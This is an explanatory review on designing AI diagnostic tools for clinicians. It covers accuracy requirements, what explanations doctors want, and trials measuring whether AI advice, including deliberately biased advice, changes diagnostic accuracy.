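| Share of fever patients with the disease | Positive results that are right, at 90% sensitivity and specificity | At 95% for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% | 68% |
| 30% | 79% | 89% |

Leptospirosis is more common during the monsoon, so most of a tool's leptospirosis warnings could be correct in July but false alarms in February.

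The sepsis study's figures are confusing for a related reason. The researchers write that the Epic module has a "sensitivity threshold" of 13% and a false positive rate of 87%. If these terms had their usual meanings, the module would flag 13% of patients with sepsis and 87% of patients without it, which would be far worse than chance. The figures probably mean that 13% of alerts were right and 87% were wrong, because they add up to 100%, as those two shares must.

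Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, in 7% of which the patient had sepsis. At the threshold they examined, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and 12% of the alerts were right. Calculating that last figure from the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence gives about 13%, because true alerts make up 2.3% of stays (0.33 × 0.07) and false alerts make up 15.8% (0.17 × 0.93). A later study of nine American hospitals found that the model's performance varied between them, so a team can't assume that the Michigan figures apply elsewhere.

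Whether it is acceptable for half of the positive results to be wrong depends on what the doctor does with them. Doxycycline is cheap and fairly safe, so a doctor might start it on a 50% chance of scrub typhus, but the same 50% would be a poor reason to stop looking for other causes. The interviewer should ask clinicians what they would do with a positive result and how many wrong ones they would tolerate. Clinicians can answer these questions from experience more easily than a question about specificity.

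A requirement for accuracy also has to name the patients, the information available and the test used to confirm the diagnosis. For example, it could read, "For adults in the first seven days of fever at district hospitals, with no antibody result entered, the tool must flag at least 90% of patients in whom later laboratory tests confirm scrub typhus, and at least two-thirds of the patients it flags must have the disease." At a prevalence of 10%, the second condition requires a specificity of 95%.

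The acceptance test needs enough patients too. If a tool flags 47 of 50 patients with scrub typhus, its measured sensitivity is 94%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%, so the true sensitivity could easily be below 90%. If it flags 470 of 500, the interval is about 92% to 96%, and the team can reasonably say the tool passed.

### Ranking wishes and settling disagreements

Interviews usually produce more wishes than a team can build, and some of them conflict. SATURN, a German project, faced both problems. It aimed to build an AI tool for GPs to use with patients whose symptoms are unclear because they have a rare disease or an unusual form of a common one. For *Requirements analysis for an AI-based clinical decision support system for general practitioners*, Schütze, Holtz and colleagues (2023) interviewed five GPs by telephone about how they handle such patients.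 The five then met online for two hours to describe an ideal tool.

The researchers rewrote the remarks in two fixed sentence patterns, first as a need (what the physician must know or have to act) and then as a user requirement (what the physician must be able to do in the system). One GP had suspected Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and had to find and order the tests online herself. The need was to know which tests would confirm or exclude a diagnosis, and the requirement was that the physician can see those tests in the system. Writing the need first is useful because it makes the team state the problem before anyone proposes a feature.

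A requirement can still lose part of what a clinician meant. Another GP said that when she searched Google, earlier examinations had already excluded many of the diagnoses it suggested. In the workshop she asked to be able to grey out such diagnoses in the tool's results. The nearest entry in the later list of functions in *Experiences With Integrating Medical Terminologies Into User Interfaces* (Neff, Schaaf and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to let users enter excluded diagnoses in the input form. When the GPs tried a prototype, one of them again asked for a way to cross out diagnoses in the results. Software could meet the requirement as written without doing what the GPs had asked for. A test based on the original remark would prevent this by having the GP exclude a suggested diagnosis in the results list and check that it turns grey.

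To rank the wishes, the researchers asked each GP to send in their top five, with a reason for each. They planned to weigh importance to the GPs against technical feasibility. The reasons are more informative than the votes. For example, one GP wanted to save unfinished cases to avoid doing the same work twice, and the GPs wanted to import data from their practice software for much the same reason, so a single function might serve both wishes.

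The votes are weak evidence, because each of the five GPs accounts for a fifth of the result and a rare need may get no votes. A team should therefore treat any requirement whose absence could harm a patient as compulsory and leave it out of the vote.

Four of the GPs' wishes ran into an obstacle.

| Wish | Obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can see their record and enter symptoms | One GP wanted patients to correct errors; another feared confusing consultations | Later workshops suggested access for individual patients, controlled by the GP |
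| Import from the practice software | The usual German data format can't be sent over the web | Manual entry in the prototype, and a workshop with software companies |
| Enter how long symptoms have lasted, and how much each matters | The hospital data and the models couldn't use this information | Left for future projects |
| Discuss cases with colleagues in the tool | A great deal of technical work | Possibly beyond the project's scope |

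The first disagreement was the easiest to settle because both GPs had a good point and a setting could satisfy both. The solution comes from *Initial User-Centred Design of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, in which Neff, Schaaf and colleagues showed the same five GPs drawings of the screens. A majority vote would have given one of the GPs a tool she didn't want. The researchers consulted patients separately, which was right, since the record is about them.

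Feasibility settled the other three, which is often unavoidable but can leave out something essential. The GPs also wanted the tool to cover common diseases, because existing symptom checkers had offered them mostly rare ones. The patient records behind SATURN's suggestions came from two university hospitals, where rare diseases are presumably more frequent than in general practice. Fixing this takes a requirement about the data, such as a set share of cases from general practice, because no change to the screens can do it.

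The GPs' tests of the system showed how much the wording of a requirement matters. Köhler, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care*, watched the five GPs enter an invented patient with Graves disease, a thyroid disorder, into the first working version. The system met the functional requirement that users can enter laboratory values, but all five searched for the values by their usual abbreviations, such as TSH for thyroid-stimulating hormone, and found nothing. A better acceptance test would check that a GP who types "TSH" finds the right field within five seconds.

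Afterwards, the GPs gave "easy to use" a median rating of 5, the top score, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the problem. The AI was not yet connected, so the test used sample diagnostic suggestions, and the researchers say it was too early to judge any benefit to patients.

The hardest conflict was between speed and detail. One GP found that entering medication would take far too long in a consultation, yet the GPs also wanted to enter more, including the duration of symptoms and family history. They asked that no field be compulsory, and the later list of functions makes every field optional. This conflicts with the fever requirement R1, because a tool can't interpret an antibody test without the day of illness.

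SATURN's GPs had suggested that the tool ask for further information based on what they had already entered. SepsisLab's ranking method could do this for any missing input, not just laboratory tests. The requirement would then be that, when the onset date is missing, the tool must still rank the diseases, state that the date is missing, and ask for it only if an early or a late date would change which disease ranks first. A tester can check this with two patients who have no onset date entered. The tool should not ask for the date if the patient has an eschar, which points to scrub typhus whatever the onset date, but it should ask if the patient has a negative leptospirosis antibody test and little else to go on.

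## What clinicians say a diagnostic tool should show

The sepsis clinicians and the German GPs were reacting to particular products. Other researchers have asked what any diagnostic tool should show its users, usually by giving clinicians a sample and noting what they found missing. The answers overlap a good deal, although the clinicians came from different specialties and several countries.

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for a particular prediction. Before using the software, they wanted to know its strengths and limits, what its makers had optimised it for, and whether it leaned a particular way, such as towards grading cancers severely. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion,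 which is more useful if you know how that colleague tends to judge.

Clinicians ask for facts about the tool, which are the same for every patient, as well as facts about the patient being diagnosed. Software that explains a tool's output usually gives only facts about the patient.

### Which patients the model learned from

Mingels and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians and AI experts, most of whom wanted to compare the doctor's current patient with the patients in the training data. The researchers showed each interviewee three kinds of document for describing a model, all filled in for the same model.

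| Document | Intended readers | Contents | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Card | Other developers | One or two pages on training data, intended uses and performance | Liked least |
| Model Facts | Clinicians | A short sheet, inspired by the fact boxes for medicines, on when to use the model and when not to | First page liked most, but the size and make-up of the training group were missing |
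| TRIPOD+AI | Readers of journal articles | A checklist for reporting a prediction model | Familiar, because it resembled a paper, but technical in places |

This comparison is rough. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, and one used bullet points, another prose and another a table, so a preference for a document could be due to its position or layout.

Clinicians wanted to know where the training patients came from, how many there were, and which groups the developers had left out, such as pregnant women. One worried that a model trained only on patients at one stage of cancer might not work for a patient at the next. Clinicians also treated a large training group as a sign of reliability. This is only partly right, since data from ten thousand patients in city hospitals are little evidence that a tool will work in a rural clinic.

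These documents have headings for training data, which may have prompted some of the requests. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) provides a partial check, based on interviews of about half an hour each with 11 other Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. In five interviews, the clinician brought up the model's background, such as its training data, validation and sample size, without being asked.

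A fever tool might meet this request with a line beside the result, such as this one with invented figures: "Trained on 2,400 adults at six district hospitals. No pregnant women. Only 9% were seen before day 4; this patient is on day 3." The last item matters most because it compares this patient with the training group, so the doctor doesn't have to.

### Performance in terms a doctor can use

Developers usually report the AUC, which the Dutch clinicians found hard to use. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand. For a tool that answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so two very different tools can have the same AUC. Suppose clinicians use each tool on 1,000 patients with fever, 100 of whom have scrub typhus.

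| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 96% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Scrub typhus patients missed | 4 | 20 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged | 180 | 36 |

A doctor deciding whether to start doxycycline would probably want tool A. Tool B would suit a doctor who stops looking for other causes after a positive result. The tool should show the last two rows on the screen. This is close to what the clinicians requested, which was the false positives and false negatives at the threshold that matters for treatment. They also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on, which developers can't decide without them.

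*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Google team behind the prostate software used the earlier interviews to write training material for pathologists. Even with the right performance figures, the pathologists couldn't work out how to use the software in their work, partly because they didn't know how often they made the same mistakes themselves. They wanted to know, if they thought a cancer was grade group 2, how likely they were to be grading it too severely and how likely the software was to do the same.

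The team compared general pathologists with the model and found that the model was particularly good at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2. The training slides then advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the software's result carefully if it was grade group 1. In a later study of 20 pathologists, participants named this advice the most useful part of the material.

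Some requests led to changes in the model itself. Pathologists asked how well the software handled specific difficulties, such as crushed tissue, but the team couldn't answer because nobody had labelled those cases. The team later added these labels, mainly to improve the model, and could then report its performance on each kind of difficulty.

For fever, an equivalent sentence would be "When doctors here suspected dengue and the tool ranked scrub typhus first, scrub typhus was confirmed in 14 of 20 patients." To write it, a developer has to record the doctor's first impression before the tool displays its ranking, and few hospital databases include these first impressions.

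### How sure the tool is

A probability indicates how uncertain a diagnosis is, but not how reliable the probability itself is. Suppose a tool gives two patients each a 40% probability of scrub typhus. The first estimate is based on 2,000 similar patients, 800 of whom had the disease, so the true figure is probably between 38% and 42%. The second is based on only 10 similar patients, 4 of whom had it, and the same calculation gives a range from 17% to 69%.

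Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care staff, and six asked for a tool to show its level of certainty or potential for bias. One doctor wanted "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals. Some of the clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues said that a certainty score would make a prediction more trustworthy. In the study by Mingels and colleagues, AI experts pressed hardest for an uncertainty band, because they wanted doctors to notice unusual patients.

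The second patient's result could appear on the screen as "40% (17–69%): few similar patients". The tool should show the reason for the wide range because, without it, a doctor can't tell whether to order another test or disregard the tool.

### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Clinicians in several studies wanted tools to give reasons instead of verdicts. One of the resident doctors interviewed by Clark and colleagues would not trust a system that kept announcing that a patient could leave intensive care, but would give more weight to "these factors support that this patient is suitable for discharge". Participants also thought staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". Another doctor, however, warned that someone who sees three options may never think of a fourth.

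SHAP is arguably the most popular way to produce a list of reasons. It starts from the model's average prediction and shows how far each finding moved the prediction for a particular patient. If the average predicted risk of scrub typhus is 10% and this patient's is 55%, a SHAP chart might show +40 percentage points for an eschar, +10 for farm work and −5 for a low white cell count.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 German cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of worsening heart failure. Each participant saw a SHAP chart and two alternative explanations of the same prediction for the same patient. One alternative was a set of counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes in the blood values that would have changed the prediction. The other was a rule, such as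 "if this value is above that limit, the risk is high".

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could understand the chart at a glance. Six thought the counterfactuals could help somewhat with choosing a treatment, though a change that lowers a model's prediction won't necessarily help the patient. Ten found the rule's content too obvious to be worth showing. Röber and colleagues found a similar preference for SHAP, but one of their clinicians found such a simple chart "not believable" for a complicated decision.

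Ten of the German participants also said that the SHAP chart matched their own view of the case. That is a weak reason to prefer it, since the chart could also match a mistaken view. Two experienced cardiologists had checked beforehand that the explanations were clinically plausible, so no participant had to deal with an implausible one.

Clinicians have asked less often for evidence against a diagnosis. In the Australian study, four participants mentioned explanations that could either reinforce or challenge their view. The clearest layout comes from researchers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instructed a language model to rank the possible diagnoses and give justifications and "opposing evidence" for each. A table could show these in two columns and list what is still unknown in a third. In *Not Another EHR* (2026), nine physicians who work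 at a technology company wanted help with those gaps. The table for a fever patient on day three might look like this.

| Possible diagnosis | For | Against | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | Low white cell count; rash that pales under pressure | Nothing so far | Rapid antigen test |
| Scrub typhus | Works in paddy fields | Low white cell count; no eschar recorded | Whether anyone has looked for an eschar |

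The last cell is useful because "no eschar recorded" can mean either that the doctor searched and found none or that nobody looked. A SHAP chart would usually show both cases the same way.

Clinicians also want to know where the tool's standards come from. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, one asked, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" A tally of themes in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) lists 13 for wanting references to the medical literature and three for wanting AI that only presents evidence. It seems that few of those clinicians would have been content with a tool that gave reasons but no advice.

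### Explanations that disagree

Different methods can explain the same prediction differently, and software normally displays only one explanation. To find out whether this would trouble clinicians, Rahman and colleagues showed them a tool's output for two real patients. The tool predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a hospital patient's warning score will trigger an alert. Two methods each listed the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alert first, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alert but ranked it differently.

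The clinicians were mostly unconcerned. Three said that different evidence could lead to the same decision, as it often does in medicine, but one of them and two others thought that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. Most cared mainly about whether the alert was right, because they would examine the patient anyway.

The researchers chose only cases in which the prediction was correct, so that participants wouldn't dismiss a good alert because of a poor explanation. The finding therefore applies to correct predictions. On a ward, the clinician doesn't yet know whether an alert is right, and an explanation that names an irrelevant vital sign might be the only hint that it's wrong. A developer could compare the methods during testing and, where they disagree about the main factor, display "main reason unclear" instead of picking one.

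### Change over time, and what no database holds

Ten of the 14 Australians wanted to see trends in measurements such as blood pressure and breathing rate, their most common design request. An intensive-care doctor in Bristol said "it's all about the trend", and a German cardiologist said he learned little from an 83% risk but would call the patient at once if the risk rose tenfold. In *CHORAL* (2026), a study of follow-up care in mental health, clinicians judged how a patient had changed from the patient's own earlier state, and whether the change had lasted, before deciding what it meant.

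A patient's own baseline matters because normal values differ between patients. A nurse in Bristol pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some patients. A tool could plot a fever patient's platelet count as a line over the days of illness, with the normal range shaded and any result from before the illness marked.

A chart of laboratory trends is easy to draw, but basing a prediction on those trends is harder. The developers trained the German prototype on single laboratory results, not time series, so it couldn't use the trends that the cardiologists asked for. The developers have to collect repeated measurements before they can meet that request.

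Clinicians use some information that is never measured. Clark and colleagues call it "end-of-bed" information, meaning what a doctor or nurse learns by looking at the patient. One doctor gave the example of delirious patients who need constant attention to keep them safe. Nurses ask senior colleagues to "eyeball" a patient. The researchers recommend presenting explanations alongside this information, but software can do this only if someone types the information in, and staff have little time for that.

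A tool can at least state what it leaves out, such as "This estimate does not include your examination." It could also offer an optional button, "Looks worse than the numbers", which takes a second to press. The developer could later check whether those patients did get worse. Twelve of the Australians said that an explanation should prompt staff to review the patient, not settle the matter. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), clinicians supervising an AI that takes patients' histories would always want to verify certain "red flag" symptoms themselves.

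### Limits, blocks and pop-ups

Mingels and colleagues mention a case that shows why a tool's limits matter. The Dutch tool INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in women who have finished treatment intended to cure it. When someone used it to choose the first treatment, its recommendations were inadequate.

All three documents in their study had space to describe limitations, but AI experts said developers tend to fill it in vaguely. Developers often lack the clinical background to foresee how a doctor might misuse a model. The experts suggested writing the warnings with clinicians and watching for misuse while clinicians try a prototype.

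The interviewees disagreed about what the software should do when a doctor uses it outside its limits. AI experts thought it safest to block the prediction. Some clinicians objected that they should judge the limits themselves, and one noted that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, and some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. Blocking could also lead to predictions based on false ages. One clinician in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* would enter a fit 80-year-old's age as 70, and software that refused patients over 75 would give that clinician another reason to do so.

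Pop-up warnings also divided the clinicians. Some expected colleagues to tire of them or ignore them, as clinicians ignored the Epic sepsis alerts. But a nurse in Bristol welcomed alerts about things that staff forget when admitting a patient, such as earlier visits and infections. Those alerts may give her new information about the patient. A pop-up about the tool's age limit would appear for every elderly patient, so she would soon stop reading it.

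A reasonable compromise needs no pop-ups and depends on whether the model has relevant training data. If the developers trained it only on adults, the tool should give no figure for a child and can show the reason in its place. For a patient slightly outside the range of the training data, the tool can show the figure with a warning attached, such as "62%, but only 14 patients over 75 in the training data".

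### Detail in layers

Clinicians differ in how much detail they want. The Dutch clinicians described themselves as curious about AI but doubted that they or their colleagues would find time to read about a model. Seven of the 14 Australians wanted explanations that were simple, concise and optional. Two neurologists in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* wanted three to five key facts at most, whereas the four radiologists in the same study preferred written explanations, which resemble their reports.

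The usual recommendation, made by Mingels, Clark, Haas and their colleagues, is to show a short summary first and more information on request. It is hard to decide what belongs in the summary. One of the Bristol doctors wanted to be able to "click down and get deeper", but also said that anything requiring several clicks would be a distraction. Clinicians may never find the additional information, as happened with the Epic sepsis module's list of factors.

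One workable test is whether a piece of information could change what the doctor does next. If so, it belongs on the first layer.

| Layer | Contents for a fever tool |
|---|---|
| Always visible | Ranked diagnoses with ranges, the main finding for and against each, and any warning that the patient is unlike the training group |
| One click | Trends, the other findings, and what is still unknown |
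| Help page and training session | Where the training patients came from, results at this hospital, published studies |

The bottom layer can't replace teaching. Interviewees in the Dutch study also wanted presentations, e-learning and practice sessions, and one clinician suggested a presentation on the day doctors can start using the tool, so that they remember it.

### Whether clinicians want an explanation at all

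Most of the 23 British doctors interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues didn't particularly want to know how an AI reads an ECG, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". Others said that experienced doctors also rely on instinct they can't explain. But in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they couldn't verify its reasoning.

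Much of this difference comes from the questions asked. The British doctors were imagining a system with guaranteed accuracy. Few people need reasons from a source that is always right, but no such system exists, and most of these doctors distrusted the ECG software they already had. One recalled being terrified when a machine reported a heart attack that the doctor couldn't see on the trace. The Romanian survey didn't mention accuracy, and it is easy for people to agree that they wouldn't trust a tool they can't check.

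What a tool should show also depends on the task. A clinician reading an ECG can check the software's answer directly against the trace, but cannot check a sepsis forecast by looking at the patient. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanation matters more in poorer countries, where doctors often lack the tests and specialists that could confirm or refute a tool's suggestion.

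The researchers also showed the British doctors a kind of explanation, ECGs with the abnormal parts highlighted in warmer colours. Most approved, although one feared that highlighting one part of the trace could make a doctor neglect another. These doctors seem to have been quite interested in where on the trace the algorithm had found something, but not in how it works.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and for less experienced staff, and become less important as users see whether it is reliable. This is plausible, and six of their 14 participants would put accurate predictions above accurate explanations. But none of the 14 reported using an AI-driven tool at work, so the participants were predicting how trust would develop over years.

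### Early psychosis: reacting to real outputs

Most of these requests are fairly general, but clinicians get more specific when they can criticise a real output, as a study of early psychosis shows. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads the transcript of a standard interview and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. They asked 28 clinical experts, including psychiatrists and psychologists, to rate seven kinds of explanation from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

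| Explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary of a symptom, with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one written summary | 4.32 |

The first two formats are the standard output of SHAP for text. They scored badly, presumably because a list of single words doesn't resemble anything a psychiatrist would use to judge a patient. The researchers had designed the other five with clinicians. The combined chart and summary scored highest, but the top four formats did not differ significantly.

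The written comments are more useful to a designer than the ratings because almost any of them could be turned into a requirement. One expert wanted bullet points instead of a paragraph. Another asked for a table of all the symptoms with the persistence, distress, interference and frequency of each, and someone else suggested ending with a severity scale. One couldn't tell whether the tool had used the whole transcript or only a summary.

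The researchers did not ask the experts what they wanted before showing them the outputs, so the study can't prove that seeing the outputs changed anyone's mind. Other studies offer some direct evidence of such an effect. The Dutch interviewees talked about representative data in general terms until they read the TRIPOD+AI example, then asked for specific tables and comparisons. The German cardiologists and nurses noticed that the SHAP chart lacked normal ranges.

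A language model wrote the summaries in the preferred formats, and an automatic check classed about 7% of their statements as contradicted. A summary can therefore be easy to understand but wrong about the patient, and the ratings couldn't reveal such errors. A developer who chooses one of these formats also needs to require every statement to link to the transcript passage that supports it.

The questionnaire also told the experts that the tool was more than 90% accurate, the kind of figure the Dutch clinicians had complained about. About 84% of the transcripts came from people at high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would be about 84% accurate.

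### Which requests recur

Some requests come up wherever researchers have asked, while others belong to one specialty or even one ward.

| Request | Who raised it | How widely it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary first, detail on demand | Intensive care in the UK and Australia, cardiology in Germany, several specialties in the Netherlands | Very widely |
| The findings behind a result | The same groups, and sepsis clinicians in the US | Very widely, though the ECG doctors cared less |
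| The patient's history and circumstances | Intensive care in the UK and Australia, sepsis clinicians, ECG doctors | Very widely |
| Certainty of the prediction | Intensive care in Australia, several specialties in the Netherlands | Probably widely |
| Trends | Intensive care, cardiology, mental health, fever specialists in India | Conditions that change while staff watch |
| Training patients and exclusions | Several specialties in the Netherlands, pathologists | Probably widely, but often only when prompted |
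| Who labelled the training data | Pathologists | Diagnoses that rest on an expert's opinion |
| Problems grouped by organ system; free beds on other wards | Intensive care in Bristol | Local |
| Parents' concerns | Children's intensive care in Australia | Children's medicine |

Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands showed clinicians the same kind of SHAP chart, and unsurprisingly both groups liked it. A request may be missing from a study because the interviewer did not ask about it. Nearly all these clinicians also work in well-equipped hospitals in rich countries. The Indian fever physicians shared the concern about time, but nobody in these studies had to diagnose without a laboratory.

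A developer of a fever tool could reasonably build a first mock-up from the widely shared requests without another round of open interviews, then show it to clinicians at the district hospitals and clinics where the tool will run. Those clinicians have to supply the local requests. For example, a nurse at a health centre may want the tool to tell her which patients to send to hospital before the last bus leaves, a request that studies in intensive care would not have found.

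## Testing whether what clinicians ask for improves their diagnoses

Clinicians may like a mock-up built from their requests and still diagnose no better with it. Their requests are good evidence of what they would welcome, because doctors know which screens confuse them and which they have no time to read. The requests are much weaker evidence of what would make doctors more accurate, because they have seldom been able to compare their diagnoses with and without the information they ask for. For example, the six clinicians who tried SepsisLab liked it, but the researchers did not measure their diagnoses.

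To test whether the information clinicians ask for improves their diagnoses, researchers have to show it to some clinicians, withhold it from others, and compare how often each group is correct. They also have to include patients for whom the tool is wrong, because clinicians often want an explanation so that they can catch the tool's mistakes.

### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive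 pulmonary disease was the cause.

Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three, from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Most of the British doctors in the ECG study had approved of a very similar display.

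The heat maps should have revealed that the models were biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map that coloured areas outside the lungs because the model was estimating the patient's age from features such as bone density.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

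Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model improved their accuracy a little, and the biased one reduced it a lot. Clinicians who saw heat maps of the biased predictions were about two percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have made no difference. Even with the heat maps, clinicians using the biased model were nine points less accurate than with no AI.

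Without heat maps, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the ordinary model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. By a rough calculation, the AI would therefore do more harm than good if more than about one prediction in five were as misleading as the biased model's (2.9 / 14.2 = 20%). With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three. On a ward, clinicians could also have examined the patient but would have had less time to look at the X-ray.

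Other researchers have found similarly small effects from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heat map came last, practice alone might explain this small gain.

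Some explanations do help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a language model's advice to physicians who were diagnosing radiology cases. A plain answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points over no advice and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, though neither gain was statistically significant. When the model set out its reasoning step by step, accuracy rose by about 12 points. This order might have been hard to predict from interviews, since one intensive-care group in Bristol thought staff would accept a set of options more readily than a single instruction.

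### How far wrong advice pulls clinicians

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

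| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a trial using only correct advice would have missed the difference between them. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

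*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. They became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations, and they adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2%. Unlike the mammography figures, however, these are percentages of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of observations, for instance, the pathologists would have adopted one in ten of its wrong answers, which would still be far better than the radiologists did.

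### Trials with language models

Many newer trials use language models, which can explain their reasoning in ordinary prose and answer questions about it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some had a language model as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so its answers were good enough to improve the physicians' work considerably, but those who had access to it gained almost nothing.

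*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer to make them. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, though physicians and AI together were not clearly better than AI alone.

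*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, found a much larger gain among beginners. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Most of the students with a model had probably adopted its answer, which was correct, so the trial doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one.

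### A study that measured accuracy and then interviewed

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) did both kinds of research on the same clinicians. Twenty American internists worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two internists read each case, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, while the other could also use AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis. Specialists who knew the full case judged the lists.

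| Who made the list | Lists that included the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Internists without help | 33.6% |
| Internists with search | 44.4% |
| Internists with AMIE | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% |

With AMIE, internists added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11, a net gain of 62. With search, they added it to 37 and dropped it from 12, a net gain of 25. Both groups took about seven minutes to revise a list.

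The researchers then interviewed five of the internists for half an hour each and analysed their notes for themes. All five found AMIE easy to use, and the internists reported more confidence in their lists. From the interviews, McDuff and colleagues concluded that the internists had used their expertise to filter out poor suggestions. But AMIE's own lists contained the correct diagnosis more often than the lists internists made with its help, so the internists had probably rejected some good suggestions too. They couldn't have reported this because they didn't know which suggestions were right.

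The interviews were more useful for explaining the gap between 51.7% and 59.1%. They suggested that internists stuck to the diagnoses they first wrote down, that their follow-up questions could lead the model to wrong answers, and that they wanted to know when its answers were uncertain. A developer could turn each finding into a design change and test it. One internist also said that AMIE helped most with simpler cases, a claim the researchers could check against the results.

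The study used published puzzles, which contain more clues than a doctor has when a patient arrives. AMIE and GPT-4 are also built on models from 2023. Current models are much more accurate and should score higher on their own, but the 2024 trial suggests that doctors' scores may not rise with them.

### What makes clinicians prefer one answer to another

A team that can't run such an experiment may show clinicians two versions of a tool and build the one they prefer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined how well such preferences track safety. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries used their platform to compare pairs of answers to medical questions, without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. The clinicians chose the better answer in each pair and rated both from −2 to +2 for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities.

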